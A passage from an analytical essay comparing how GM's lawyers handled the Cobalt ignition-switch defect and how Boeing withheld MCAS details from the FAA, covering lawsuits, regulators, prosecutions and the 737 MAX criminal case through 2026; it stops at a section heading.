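Two weeks before the Tennessee crash, a 35-year-old woman in Virginia survived a crash in a 2005 Cobalt with serious head injuries and broken ribs. Her airbags did not open either. In the spring of 2012, at about the time of GM's first salvage-yard tests, the plaintiffs in her case, who had just one crashed car, found the company's December 2005 service bulletin and reached the same conclusion as GM's engineers, that the switch was the cause.

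GM had weakened the warning in that bulletin by removing the word "stall" to avoid attracting NHTSA's attention, but this did little to protect the company in court. The trooper, the Indiana University investigators and the plaintiffs in Virginia and Georgia all found the bulletin anyway, and the plaintiffs used it against GM.

The Virginia plaintiffs' lawsuit brought GM information that its own staff had missed for five years, and the lawyers passed it to the right people in a few weeks. On 12 June 2012 the plaintiffs' expert blamed the switch in a report that cited both the bulletin and the Indiana University study. The study had been public since 2007, but Valukas testified that GM did not have a copy until a plaintiff's expert supplied one. GM's outside counsel forwarded the report to the airbag lawyer in early July, and late that month the airbag lawyer sent the study to the senior manager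 of Product Investigations, the recall lawyer and the airbag engineer.

GM's lawyers also discussed the expert's report in late July. A newly hired lawyer asked why the company had not recalled the Cobalt. The others replied that the engineers were looking into the problem but had not yet found a solution. The new lawyer took this to mean that the legal department had done all it could.

This was a poor answer, especially from lawyers. The five-day deadline for reporting a safety defect applies even when there is no repair yet, and by July the engineers had known for two months that the weak switches could disable the airbags. The lawyers could have asked what was stopping GM from deciding that the switch was a safety defect, then told the people responsible that the lack of a repair was not a good enough reason.

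### The Georgia case and the expert

The Georgia lawsuit, usually called the Melton case, concerned the 29-year-old woman whose Cobalt allegedly lost its power steering in March 2010. Nine days before her crash, GM had recalled Cobalts for an unrelated power steering fault, acknowledging that loss of power steering was a safety defect in itself. After that, GM could hardly argue that a switch that cut off the power steering was only an inconvenience, regardless of its effect on the airbags.

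The plaintiffs' lawyer had found the 2005 bulletin and asked GM whether it had changed the design of the switch. GM denied any change that would affect the torque. In April 2013 the lawyer questioned DeGiorgio under oath and showed him X-rays of an old switch and a new one. DeGiorgio still denied knowing of a change.

GM's investigator had put much the same question to DeGiorgio a year earlier and had accepted his answer. The plaintiffs' lawyer had good reason to doubt GM's answers and an expert to check them. The lawsuit produced evidence of the change, which GM's own inquiry had failed to find in 20 months even though GM had a written record of it.

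But the lawsuit then began to slow the investigation. DeGiorgio is the only source for the claim that his supervisors told him to leave the matter to the legal department, and he had reason to shift some of the blame to others. The recall lawyer, however, learned what had happened at the deposition without relying on DeGiorgio. Around 2 May, the lawyer authorized GM to hire an outside expert to explain why only older cars had the problem. Product Investigations had asked for an expert, but GM hired him in connection with the Georgia lawsuit.

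GM's investigator waited for the expert before resuming his own work. The expert had his answer by July, but neither the investigator nor the senior manager of Product Investigations heard it from him until GM had settled the case, at the end of August.

There may have been an innocent reason for this. Hiring one expert for both purposes avoids paying for the same tests twice, and companies often hire experts through their lawyers because the law can protect work done for a lawsuit from disclosure. Although GM later admitted that some of its staff had deliberately delayed the recall, it did not say that they had hired the expert to delay it. But GM did not have to stop its own investigator to defend the lawsuit. He could have taken two switches apart in an afternoon, as DeGiorgio had done the day after his deposition.

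On 22 July, GM's outside counsel urged the company to settle. According to the GM Statement of Facts, they saw "little doubt" that a jury would find the switch defective and unreasonably dangerous. They warned that the plaintiffs' lawyer could argue convincingly that GM "essentially has done nothing to correct the problem for the last nine years". GM paid $5 million, but it did not put the switch into the formal recall process until November.

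Before the recall, GM's outside counsel wrote the plainest account of the company's failure by anyone working for it, but GM treated the letter as advice about one lawsuit. The letter also shows why lawyers might dislike internal investigations. Counsel named GM's engineering inquiries of 2004 and 2005, and the continuing investigation, as evidence that the plaintiffs could use. An investigation that ends in a recall is much easier to defend, but these documents were dangerous to GM because its engineers had described the problem and the company had then not fixed the cars.

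GM also kept its settlements secret. At the July 2014 hearing where Valukas testified, Senator Richard Blumenthal argued that the information in them could have saved lives, and asked Millikin to recommend unsealing them. Millikin refused, saying the responsible government agencies could see the documents. Some families had settled before they knew about the switch, and Kenneth Feinberg's compensation fund let them reopen their claims. The secrecy probably made it harder for one family to learn from another's case, but it was not decisive, since the plaintiffs in Virginia and Georgia found the bulletin without GM's settlement files.

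### Words, notes and answers to the regulator

The prospect of lawsuits also affected what GM's staff wrote down. In 2008 GM trained engineers to avoid words such as "defect" and "safety". The training had some justification, because both words have a legal meaning, engineers can use them carelessly, and a plaintiff's lawyer can read an old email to a jury as if it were the engineer's considered judgment.

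But GM's recall procedure depended on those words. Its committees had to decide whether a problem was a safety defect, and the engineers who knew most about the problem had learned not to call it one. An engineer who follows such advice will describe a dangerous fault in much the same language as an annoying one. The advice came too late to explain why GM treated stalling as a nuisance in 2005, but it would have made that mistake harder to correct.

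Some employees told Valukas's team that they took no notes at safety meetings because they believed GM's lawyers did not want them to. The team found no lawyer who had given that instruction. This is weak evidence that the legal department suppressed records, but it suggests that employees had come to see written records as a danger to the company. Notes would have been a particularly useful check on the GM nod. Without a record of who had promised to do what, people could more easily forget their promises, and Valukas had more trouble finding out later who had made them.

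GM could be just as guarded with its regulator. Senator Kelly Ayotte said at the July 2014 hearing that when NHTSA asked about fatal crashes, GM sometimes replied that the answer was protected by attorney-client privilege, that it had not assessed the matter, or that it "opts not to respond". Attorney-client privilege protects communications between a company and its lawyers, but not the underlying facts, such as the position of an ignition switch. Ayotte also blamed NHTSA for accepting such answers.

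### Four warnings about punitive damages

Senator Claire McCaskill, who chaired the hearing, listed four times that GM's outside lawyers had warned the legal department that the company could face punitive damages over these cars. The warnings came in October 2010, July 2011, April 2012 and April 2013. The last three came around the time of important steps in the investigation. GM's lawyers first met Product Investigations in July 2011, engineers identified the probable cause shortly before April 2012, and the plaintiffs' lawyer produced the X-rays in April 2013.

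A lawyer who warns a client about punitive damages is saying that a jury may find the client's conduct outrageous. McCaskill called such a warning "a blinking red light".

Yet Millikin testified that nobody passed the warnings on to him. GM also did not tell its board about them or set money aside to pay punitive damages. Insurance Journal listed the lawyers' failure to heed the warnings among the main findings of the Valukas report.

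GM's process for approving settlements probably contributed. After the recall, Millikin ordered that every case involving a death or serious injury be brought to him before settlement or trial "regardless of the amount". The phrase implies that the size of the payment had previously helped determine how far up the company a case was sent. Millikin said that even the $5 million Georgia settlement did not alert him to the defect.

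The size of a settlement is a sensible basis for deciding who must approve it, but a bad one for finding dangerous products. Compensation depends heavily on the victim's age and earnings. McCaskill gave the example of an 81-year-old victim, whose family could expect a smaller award because she was near the end of her life, although her age did not make the defect any less dangerous. A company can also settle early for a small sum because its lawyers recognize that it would lose, so the strongest evidence of a defect may lead to a payment too small to need the general counsel's attention.

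When GM settled a case, the warning in it also went no further. Once the plaintiff agreed not to sue, a jury could no longer award punitive damages in that case, and the lawyer responsible could close the file. McCaskill described GM's approach as "whack-a-mole". GM treated the next crash as a new case, with a new estimate of what it might cost.

Slavitt offers a more sympathetic explanation in his ACC Docket article. He writes that outside lawyers are so cautious that they see a substantial risk of losing in almost every case, and raise the possibility of punitive damages whenever the plaintiff asks for them, so in-house lawyers learn to discount their predictions. This is a fair reason for not alarming the general counsel in October 2010, but it is less convincing after four warnings about the same cars in 30 months. During that time, GM's own engineers found that the plaintiffs were right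 about the switch.

The most likely reason the lawyers did not raise the Cobalt cases with Millikin is that they regarded the cases as expensive but routine. They do not seem to have been afraid of him. He testified that his lawyers frequently brought him safety concerns, and that some of the lawyers who did so were among those GM later dismissed.

### What the general counsel knew

Millikin had worked at GM for 37 years and had been its general counsel since July 2009. In his written statement to the Senate, *Testimony of Michael P. Millikin* (2014), he said that he first learned of the Cobalt's defective switch in the first week of February 2014. That would have been within about a week of the vice presidents' vote for a recall. He said he would have acted earlier if he had known earlier.

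His department had known more than he said he did. Millikin himself thought his staff had enough information to act by the time of the Georgia deposition in April 2013. Prosecutors dated GM's knowledge to the spring of 2012, when the engineers told the recall lawyer that the switch was the probable cause. In the week of the hearing, The New York Times reported that GM had kept silent when NHTSA asked about fatal crashes. Millikin replied that most of GM's answers to the agency predated his appointment as general counsel. He conceded that one dated from his tenure, but said it had not come to his attention.

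None of this proves that Millikin knew about the defect. The GM Statement of Facts traces knowledge of it to the recall lawyer and GM's safety director, and does not mention the general counsel. Valukas, whose firm already worked for GM, found that top executives had known few details, and nobody at the hearing produced a document that contradicted Millikin.

McCaskill argued that he should have known, and told Mary Barra that his ignorance showed either gross negligence or gross incompetence. Barra defended him as a man of "incredibly high integrity" who had a system for hearing about such problems, and blamed senior lawyers who had not used it. McCaskill was unpersuaded, and pointed out that Eric Shinseki, the veterans affairs secretary, had recently lost his job over scheduling failures that nobody had told him about.

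McCaskill has the better argument, because a system that relies on lawyers to recognize an exceptional case will fail when they have come to think of such cases as normal. A rule that lawyers must tell the general counsel about any second warning of punitive damages on the same model would have alerted him to the Cobalt in July 2011. Slavitt, who defends much of what the junior lawyers did, thinks the Valukas report may have been too lenient towards the senior ones. He writes that they seem to have been isolated from the people who worked for them, and that they should have made clear that they expected junior lawyers to escalate concerns.

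### Defending the company and advising it

In his Jotwell review of the Valukas report, W. Bradley Wendel suggests GM's lawyers confused two jobs. A litigator defends the company against a claim and tries to limit what it pays. Corporate counsel advises the company on what it ought to do, which may include recalling a product that the litigator is defending in court. Wendel thinks the litigator's mindset can explain much of what the dismissed lawyers did.

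GM's lawyers seem to have been quite good litigators. They settled the Georgia case before a jury could hear the evidence, on terms that a company with $150 billion in revenue could easily afford. But they also had information that GM needed for its recall decisions, and litigators have little reason to volunteer it. The litigator's outlook may also have spread beyond the legal department. In July 2013, NHTSA officials told GM that it tended to concentrate on proving that a problem was not a safety defect. That is natural in defending a lawsuit, but it is a bad way to decide whether to warn drivers.

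Wendel finds it remarkable that GM dismissed the lawyers for doing too little, and he does not accuse them of taking part in a cover-up. He concludes that an in-house lawyer must refer a problem to the right person and then check that the person has acted. At their meeting in July 2012, for example, the lawyers knew that the engineers were aware of the defect, but the new lawyer's question should have led someone to ask for a date.

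Slavitt gives the fullest defence of the lawyers. He argues that GM received hundreds or perhaps thousands of claims a year about every part of its cars, which made a pattern harder to see before anyone knew which cases mattered. He imagines claims about the ignition rising from three a year to 12 while claims about several other parts were also rising. The increase might be chance, or plaintiffs' lawyers might have heard about one another's successes and brought similar cases. The Valukas report contains no statistical analysis that could rule out either explanation. GM was also close to collapse for part of the period and went bankrupt in 2009, so a junior lawyer might well have hesitated to bother senior colleagues with what looked like an ordinary product problem.

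This is a good defence of the lawyers up to 2010 but has little bearing on what they did later. By early 2011 an engineer had explained to them how an ignition in the wrong position disabled the airbags. A year later the recall lawyer also knew why the ignition moved. No one needs statistics to see that a mechanical fault shared by hundreds of thousands of cars will cause more crashes.

Slavitt also worries that lawyers who take over engineering decisions lose their independence, because colleagues come to see them as another faction. He compares them to umpires, who are essential to a baseball game but do not play in it. But he concedes that umpires must sometimes step in when a fight breaks out, and that GM's lawyers should have pushed the process forward or found someone who would.

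In 2011 and early 2012 the lawyers did roughly that, and it worked. The recall lawyer had approved GM's public statement about the Cobalt in June 2005, attended the meetings of July 2011 and March 2012, and heard about the switch the day after the first salvage-yard tests. The engineers had already identified the defect, so pressing for a recall would not have meant overruling them.

The public has heard little from the dismissed employees. Millikin confirmed that some had received pay or benefits they had not already earned, and said none had challenged their dismissal. Their agreements with GM allowed them to speak to regulators and answer questions from government bodies. When Blumenthal asked whether they could talk to reporters and customers, Millikin said he would have to check.

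### What GM paid and what it had to change

NHTSA's penalties were small. The agency fined GM in April 2014 for missing a deadline, after the company had left about a third of 107 questions unanswered. GM then admitted in a settlement with the agency that it had reported the defect late, and paid the maximum penalty of $35 million.

The criminal case cost far more, partly because of GM's own public statements. Prosecutors charged GM with concealing the defect from NHTSA and with wire fraud against customers. They argued that after telling the public in June 2005 that the switch was not a safety problem, GM had a duty to correct that assurance when it learned otherwise. The assurance had probably spared GM some bad publicity at the time, but ten years later it helped prosecutors charge the company with fraud. Prosecutors also pointed to about 800 used cars with the defective switch that dealers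 sold from the spring of 2012, which GM had certified as safe, including their ignition systems and keys.

GM forfeited $900 million and agreed not to claim a tax deduction for it. Prosecutors gave the company credit for volunteering documents that attorney-client privilege would have protected. This is one of the few points in the case where legal exposure clearly encouraged GM to be open, though the recall was already under way by then.

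The 2015 agreement also required GM to pay for an independent monitor for three years. The monitor had to review how well GM informed the people responsible for recalls about allegations and engineering analyses from lawsuits and from claims that had not reached court. The monitor also had to check whether GM corrected earlier statements about safety, followed its own recall process and dealt with known defects in the used cars it certified.

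The monitor could interview any GM employee in the United States and had to report to the prosecutors at least every four months. GM had to adopt the monitor's recommendations unless the prosecutors accepted an objection. But the monitor could not review whether a particular recall decision was correct. GM also kept its attorney-client privilege, promising only its "best efforts" to provide the information in privileged documents in another way. This limit was awkward because the monitor had to trace information from lawsuits, where many of the most useful documents are likely to be privileged.

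Millikin had already made changes of his own. He assigned a senior lawyer to advise Jeff Boyer, GM's new head of vehicle safety, and hired an outside firm to review how GM handled lawsuits. When a case involving a death or serious injury came to him for approval, his staff now had to point out any open engineering questions.

If that rule had existed in 2011, the Tennessee case would have reached the general counsel before GM settled it, along with the engineer's explanation of why the airbags had failed. That was almost three years before the recall. The rule still relies on the general counsel to ask what has happened to the other cars. It also takes effect only after someone has died or been badly hurt and the case is close to settlement or trial, which in the Tennessee case would have been more than a year after the crash.

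GM would probably have recalled the Cobalt even later if nobody had sued. Its lawyers learned from claims about the crashes they brought to Product Investigations in 2011, and the Georgia plaintiffs revealed that the switch had been changed, which DeGiorgio had denied. But GM used much of this information to decide which cases to settle, and in 2013 it slowed the recall investigation by letting it wait for a lawsuit about the same defect.

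## What Boeing told and did not tell its regulator

MCAS had harmed nobody before Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018, so lawsuits played no part in how Boeing designed it. Boeing's main worry was what the FAA might require. Closer FAA review of the software could delay certification. If the FAA required simulator training for pilots, the 737 MAX would be more expensive for airlines to adopt, and Boeing would owe one of its biggest customers a discount.

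### The price of simulator training

When a manufacturer updates an airliner, the FAA decides how much extra training pilots of the older version need. It grades this "differences training" from Level A, which can mean reading a bulletin, to Level E. According to the Justice Department's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021) with Boeing, a pilot could finish Level B on a tablet in hours, while Level D generally meant training in a full-flight simulator. If the FAA required Level D, airlines would have to pay for simulators that cost millions of dollars and would lose revenue while their pilots trained.

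Boeing designed the 737 MAX to need no more than Level B training. In December 2011 it signed a contract with Southwest Airlines for 150 of them. If Boeing missed this target and the FAA required simulator training for pilots of the previous 737, it would have had to take at least $1 million off each aircraft, according to the House report quoted by AirInsight. The discount on that month's order would have come to at least $150 million. Prosecutors later used Boeing's own assessment to put its savings from avoiding simulator training at $243.6 million. Boeing also risked losing sales, since an airline that had to send its pilots to a simulator anyway had less reason to prefer the 737 MAX to the new Airbus.

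Mark Forkner, a Boeing technical pilot who dealt with the FAA on training, wrote in December 2014 that if Boeing lost Level B, the blame would be "thrown squarely on my shoulders". He imagined colleagues saying he had cost the company tens of millions of dollars.

It was legitimate for Boeing to want Level B, since pilots may not need much training if an updated aircraft handles like the old one. But the FAA set the training level based on the differences between the two aircraft, and it relied on Boeing to disclose those differences.

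### A new system described as an old one

In May 2013 some Boeing employees recorded a problem in the company's compliance database: "Every new buzzword represents a company and airline cost". A new name meant new manuals and training. They suggested dropping the name MCAS and treating the software as a revision of speed trim, an existing 737 function that also moved the stabilizer automatically.

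By 7 June they had settled on a compromise in which Boeing would keep the name MCAS internally but describe the software to outsiders as an addition to speed trim. According to the minutes, there might be "greater certification and training impact" if Boeing emphasized that MCAS was a new function. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that an authorized representative approved the plan. The FAA's own engineers received the description but not the reason for it. The committee obtained the minutes about six years after they were written, following the crashes.

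Senior managers did not attend the meeting, but they had the same worry. On 4 May Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, had sent senior engineers a list of risks to the programme. One was that an autopilot change "driven by the addition of MCAS" could push training beyond 16 hours of Level B.

Boeing replied to the committee in a September 2020 letter that its employees had repeatedly told the FAA, foreign regulators and customers about MCAS, using its name and describing it as a "new" system. Boeing added that the 2013 team had decided to keep the name. The committee's staff accepted that Boeing had not hidden MCAS's existence, but pointed out that the letter left out the other half of the plan, which was to present MCAS outside the company as part of speed trim.

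The Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing had presented MCAS as a modification of speed trim that would activate only in limited conditions, so the FAA did not review it in detail. That description was technically accurate, which made it more convincing. A panel of international aviation authorities, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, thought that if FAA engineers had fully understood MCAS, they would probably have required an "issue paper", a document that sets out an unusual certification question. The 737 MAX had 88 issue papers, none of them specifically about MCAS. The panel believed that an issue paper on MCAS would probably have revealed that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator, the surface pilots use to raise the nose.

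The FAA could also have compared the 737 MAX with Boeing's KC-46, an Air Force refuelling tanker that already had a version of MCAS. The tanker's version used at least two angle-of-attack sensors and moved the stabilizer only once per activation, and the pilot could stop it by pulling back on the stick. The 737 MAX version had none of these safeguards, and anyone who asked what was new about it would have had a good chance of noticing.

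### The chief technical pilot and the manuals

One group at the FAA decided whether the 737 MAX met safety standards, and another, the Aircraft Evaluation Group, decided how much training its pilots needed. The two groups had separate staff and managers, and dealt with separate teams at Boeing. Forkner led the team that supplied information to the Aircraft Evaluation Group.

In June 2015 Forkner and other Boeing employees told the Aircraft Evaluation Group that MCAS could activate only in a high-speed, wind-up turn, a steep test manoeuvre that airline pilots would not normally fly. This was true at the time. At 8 a.m. on 30 March 2016, Teal and Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the programme, approved a stronger version that could also activate at low speeds. At 11.16 a.m. Forkner emailed an official in the group to ask if Boeing could remove MCAS from the flight crew manual and training material.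 He wrote that it "only operates WAY outside of the normal operating envelope". The official, who did not know about the redesign, agreed.

The committee could not establish whether Forkner knew what his superiors had approved three hours earlier. Leverkuhn said he had not known about the request, and Teal said he did not recall it. Both thought someone should have told Forkner about the redesign, but neither was certain that anyone had.

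Boeing told the FAA's certification staff that MCAS could now activate across nearly the whole speed range, including around take-off and landing, but nobody told the Aircraft Evaluation Group. The group still believed that MCAS was limited to the test manoeuvre when it provisionally chose Level B in August 2016. Forkner told colleagues that the programme's management was "VERY happy".

On 15 November 2016 Forkner messaged a fellow technical pilot about the simulator session in which he had found MCAS operating at low speed. He wrote that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". His colleague answered that it was not a lie, because no one had told the two of them. Up to this point it was an honest mistake, and they could have corrected it with a short email to the FAA.

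On 17 January 2017 a Boeing employee, whom the committee identifies as Forkner, asked the Aircraft Evaluation Group to delete MCAS from its training report. In the email, which the Justice Department quoted in its criminal charge against Boeing, the employee repeated the earlier reason, that MCAS was "way outside the normal operating envelope". Boeing sent the final report to airlines that July. The Aircraft Evaluation Group learned of MCAS's wider operating range only after the Lion Air crash, nearly two years after Forkner's messages.

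Deccan Herald reports that Forkner's lawyers have said he did not mislead regulators and would never endanger pilots or passengers. When the messages became public, Boeing relayed his lawyer's explanation that he had been reacting to a simulator that was not working properly. That could explain some of his alarmed remarks about the software's behaviour. It is a less convincing explanation for his remark about having lied, which suggests he believed the low-speed activation was a real feature of the aircraft. In another message from that month, he boasted of "jedi-mind tricking" regulators into accepting the training the FAA had accepted, according to a fact sheet from the House Transportation Committee (2020).

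Taking MCAS out of the manuals also removed information that some customers had already received. In July 2014 Forkner and a colleague had given Southwest a 75-page presentation that described MCAS on two slides. Southwest did not pass this on to its pilots. After the Lion Air crash, Indonesian investigators noted that a crew who had never heard of MCAS might mistake it for speed trim, although MCAS moved the stabilizer faster. Boeing had encouraged regulators to think of MCAS as speed trim too.

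Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, told the committee in October 2019 that the company wanted to avoid giving pilots more information than was useful. The 2013 minutes record different reasons, which concern cost and certification, though Muilenburg's principle is reasonable because an overloaded manual can also cause accidents. At the same hearing, John Hamilton, the chief engineer of Boeing's airliner division, accepted that pilots wanted more information and said the company would add it.

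### The alert that most aircraft did not have

Boeing intended every 737 MAX to have an alert that told pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. But its software supplier, now called Collins Aerospace, had linked the alert to an optional display. The alert worked only on aircraft whose buyers had paid for that display, which left more than 80% of the fleet without a working alert.

Boeing missed the fault when it tested the software in July 2015 and found it only in August 2017, three months after the aircraft began to carry passengers. Systems engineers, pilots and crew specialists reviewed the fault, and in September Boeing decided to postpone the repair until 2020, when it would introduce a larger model. An authorized representative consented. Boeing drafted a notice to airlines but never sent it, and the House report could not explain why.

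Boeing did not tell the FAA or the airlines about the fault until after the Lion Air crash, more than a year later. In the meantime it kept delivering aircraft without a working alert. In August 2018, about ten weeks before the crash, it produced a manual for Lion Air that described and pictured the alert as if it worked.

Boeing publicly blamed the supplier. It also said the missing alert did not make the aircraft less safe and that its senior leaders had not known about the fault before the crash. The FAA agreed that its safety rules did not require the alert. But Dan Elwell, then acting head of the agency, wrote that once the alert was part of the approved design, it had to work on every aircraft. Boeing was therefore knowingly delivering aircraft that did not match the design the FAA had approved. The committee knew of no FAA action to hold Boeing accountable for this.

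The alert could not have stopped MCAS, and it might have further distracted a crew already fighting the aircraft. It would have been most useful on the flight the day before the crash. If the captain's write-up had included a sensor disagreement warning, a mechanic might have checked the newly fitted sensor. The committee's staff counted this as one of three missed chances to discover the bad sensor, along with the workshop's tests and the check at installation.

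Boeing had classified the broken alert as a minor fault, as GM had done with stalling, and people who considered it minor felt little need to tell anyone. A notice would have taken little effort, but it would have shown customers that their aircraft lacked something Boeing had promised. The Southwest contract does not explain this silence, because nobody has suggested that a broken alert would have led to simulator training.

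### The months between the crashes

After Lion Air flight 610 crashed on 29 October 2018, Boeing could not have doubted that MCAS was a safety matter. On 6 November it sent airlines a bulletin on how pilots should respond to a false angle-of-attack reading. Neither the bulletin nor the emergency directive that the FAA issued the next day mentioned MCAS. Boeing described the software to airlines on 10 November, after some had asked for more information. Dan Carey, then president of the union for American Airlines pilots, later called the failure to tell pilots about MCAS a "huge error of omission".

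In a presentation on 17 December, Boeing told the FAA that its engineers and test pilots had considered repeated activations of MCAS during development and had judged them no worse than a single activation. Boeing conceded that this reasoning was in a June 2016 email and not in the formal certification records.

Boeing's emails from that month show how weak the reasoning was. A test pilot had found MCAS undoing his attempts to trim the aircraft. When an engineer asked what would happen if the angle-of-attack reading was faulty, a colleague wrongly replied that MCAS "shuts down immediately". Another wrote that he did not think it was a safety issue, although a pilot fighting MCAS could "over time find themselves in a large mistrim", with the stabilizer far out of position. Participants in a meeting on 22 June decided that no redesign was needed. Boeing described this discussion to the FAA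 only after repeated MCAS activations had brought down the Lion Air flight.

In an internal analysis dated 3 December 2018, the FAA itself estimated that if nobody changed the software, the 737 MAX fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, or roughly one every two or three years. The agency uses such estimates to decide how long an aircraft may keep flying before a repair. In this case, it relied on its November directive to protect passengers while Boeing rewrote the software.

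The FAA did not publish the estimate, and airlines and pilots did not have it when they were deciding whether to fly the aircraft. The committee released it at a hearing on 11 December 2019, a year after the FAA made it and nine months after the second crash. Steve Dickson, by then the head of the FAA, conceded at the hearing that the result of the agency's decision had not been satisfactory.

In fairness to the FAA, the figure of 15 assumed that the aircraft would fly for decades without a repair, and the agency expected one within months. But the estimate also assumed that 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly to a false activation. The FAA had never heard about the test pilot's slow reaction in the simulator, although Boeing had recorded it in six versions of an internal document, the last in June 2018. The result might have made the FAA doubt that only one crew in 100 would fail. If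 two failed, the expected number of crashes would double.

On 30 January 2019 Boeing was still defending its decision to leave MCAS out of the training material. A deputy head of its organization of authorized representatives wrote to the Aircraft Evaluation Group that the rationale "remains valid", arguing that the software made no difference to flight safety or to the knowledge and skills pilots needed. The FAA was not much more critical. In a February draft of a review it never finished, it found gaps in what Boeing had told it about MCAS but no breach of the rules.

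### Prosecutors first, the safety regulator eight months later

Boeing found Forkner's messages of November 2016 while responding to the Justice Department's criminal investigation. It gave them to prosecutors in February 2019, a few weeks before the Ethiopian Airlines crash, but not to the FAA until October, when the agency was deciding whether the grounded aircraft could fly again and what training pilots should have. Dickson immediately wrote to Muilenburg to demand an explanation of the messages and the delay.

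Later that month, Muilenburg told a Senate committee that he had learned before the second crash that such a document existed, but had not known the details until it became public. He said he had relied on the company's lawyers to deal with it appropriately.

Boeing could have told the FAA that the company's chief technical pilot had known since 2016 that the agency's training decision rested on wrong information, even though its lawyers could defend not sending the agency the messages themselves. The lawyers did not hide the messages. They gave them to the prosecutors investigating the company, who could have passed them on. The FAA was a potential victim and witness in the same investigation, so a careful lawyer might well have hesitated to send it evidence directly.

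The messages probably would not have prevented the second crash. By February 2019 the FAA already knew that MCAS could activate at low speeds and that a false reading could trigger it. From the messages, the agency would have learned less about the software than about how far to trust what Boeing said about it. An official who had just received the letter of 30 January would have read it differently after seeing Forkner admit that he had misinformed the regulator. That might have led the FAA to require training sooner, though the crash was only weeks away.

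The criminal investigation therefore brought the messages out of Boeing's files, but they went to people who had no power to ground an aircraft. Something similar had happened at GM in 2013, when the expert on the ignition switch reported to the lawyers defending a lawsuit before he reported to the engineers. Lawyers at both companies treated safety information mainly as evidence. Boeing's delay is harder to excuse because one aircraft had already crashed and the FAA was reviewing the software.

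Boeing was not especially forthcoming with prosecutors either, despite the prospect of leniency. The Justice Department gave the company no credit for voluntary disclosure and only partial credit for cooperation. It said Boeing's response had "frustrated" the first six months of the investigation. Prosecutors also said the two pilots kept misleading people after the Lion Air crash. In a statement quoted by The Gate, a travel blog, prosecutors said the pilots had concealed what they knew about the change to MCAS from both the FAA and others at Boeing.

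### Two pilots, or a company and its regulator

In January 2021 prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States and suspended the case under a deferred prosecution agreement. The statement of facts, which Boeing accepted as true, centres on how Forkner and his fellow technical pilot deceived the Aircraft Evaluation Group. According to the agreement, the misconduct was not widespread, senior management did not facilitate it, and other employees told the FAA's certification staff about the expanded MCAS. Partly for these reasons, prosecutors decided that Boeing did not need an independent monitor.

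The House report gives a much broader explanation, blaming faulty engineering assumptions, a lack of transparency by Boeing's management and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". Boeing told the committee that it had discussed the wider range of MCAS with the FAA many times, and that FAA staff had seen the new version during flight tests. Teal maintained that the aircraft was safe as designed and that the company had followed its process.

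The two accounts differ partly because the prosecutors and the committee had different jobs. Prosecutors needed a crime they could prove, and a false statement to a government agency is much easier to prove than a bad safety culture. The committee was asking why two aircraft had crashed, and the pilots' deception is only part of the answer. If Forkner had told the Aircraft Evaluation Group everything in November 2016, the group might have required simulator training and put MCAS back in the manuals. That could well have saved lives, but the software would still have relied on one sensor.

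The prosecutors' account of two dishonest pilots also does not explain everything Boeing withheld. A different group of employees came up with the 2013 plan, with a representative's approval. Others decided not to tell airlines about the broken alert, and several authorized representatives knew about the slow simulator run and kept it within the company.

The committee has less support for implying that managers directed the concealment. Its own evidence suggests that Teal and Leverkuhn lacked important facts, and no senior official attended the 2013 meeting. Management certainly made Level B a design objective and agreed to pay Southwest if Boeing missed it. After that, employees didn't need an order to keep quiet, because they could see which facts were unwelcome.

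The FAA also deserves some of the blame. Its certification staff knew that MCAS had expanded, but the Aircraft Evaluation Group, which was setting the training, did not. Boeing knew it had told only one of the two groups, but a conversation between them could also have exposed the problem. The international panel found that Boeing's information about MCAS had reached the FAA in fragments, through groups with little connection to each other. A regulator of complex aircraft should expect this and assign someone to put the fragments together.

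### How the criminal case ended

Boeing's 2021 agreement totaled just over $2.5 billion, but less than a tenth of that was a criminal penalty. Airlines were to receive $1.77 billion, including whatever Boeing had already paid them, and the victims' families $500 million. The penalty was $243.6 million, exactly what prosecutors said Boeing had saved by avoiding simulator training, and the minimum in a range that went up to twice that amount. A fine equal to the gain is a poor deterrent, because a company that expects to escape detection some of the time would still expect to profit from cheating. The grounding and the compensation cost Boeing far more, but only because the aircraft had crashed.

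A Texas jury acquitted Forkner of fraud in March 2022. That October, Reed O'Connor, the judge in Boeing's case, ruled that the conspiracy had directly and proximately harmed the relatives of people who died in the crashes. This made the relatives crime victims with a right to be heard.

According to the Justice Department's case page, *United States v. The Boeing Company*, prosecutors found in May 2024 that Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement by failing to set up and enforce an adequate programme to prevent fraud. Boeing agreed that July to plead guilty, but O'Connor rejected the deal in December. On 29 May 2025 the two sides signed a non-prosecution agreement instead, and the department asked O'Connor to dismiss the charge.

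Under the new agreement, Boeing would pay or invest another $1.1 billion in fines, compensation for the families and its own safety work, according to Fortune (2025). It could also choose its own compliance consultant and would again have no independent monitor. The department argued that Boeing might escape further punishment if the case went to trial. That risk was real, particularly after Forkner's acquittal, although Boeing had promised in 2021 not to dispute the facts at trial.

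O'Connor dismissed the charge on 6 November 2025. The families' lawyer, writing for The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), says the judge agreed with many of their objections and said the agreement was not in the public interest, but found no legal basis for blocking it. The families appealed, and on 31 March 2026 the Fifth Circuit court of appeals rejected their petitions in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026). The judges held that prosecutors had consulted the families adequately and that the court had no jurisdiction to review whether the dismissal served the public interest. They also refused to consider the families' complaints about the 2021 agreement, which were moot because Boeing had broken that agreement and it no longer bound anyone.

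The families asked the full court to review this, arguing that it let companies exploit a "mootness" loophole (Chiem, 2026, *737 Max Families Ask Full 5th Circ. To Weigh DOJ-Boeing Deal*). The court refused to rehear the case (Curley, May 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*). Prosecutors can revive the charge if Boeing breaks the 2025 agreement. Otherwise the criminal case will end without a trial of the company or a conviction.

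## What executives and boards had to know, and whether personal liability would have helped

Prosecutors charged one Boeing employee, Mark Forkner, over the 737 MAX, and a jury acquitted him. They charged no one at GM over the ignition switch. Executives and directors at both companies said they had learned of the danger too late, which was a good defence under most of the laws that applied to them. Whether it should have been depends on how much they knew, and on what they would have done if ignorance had not protected them.

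### How far up the warnings went

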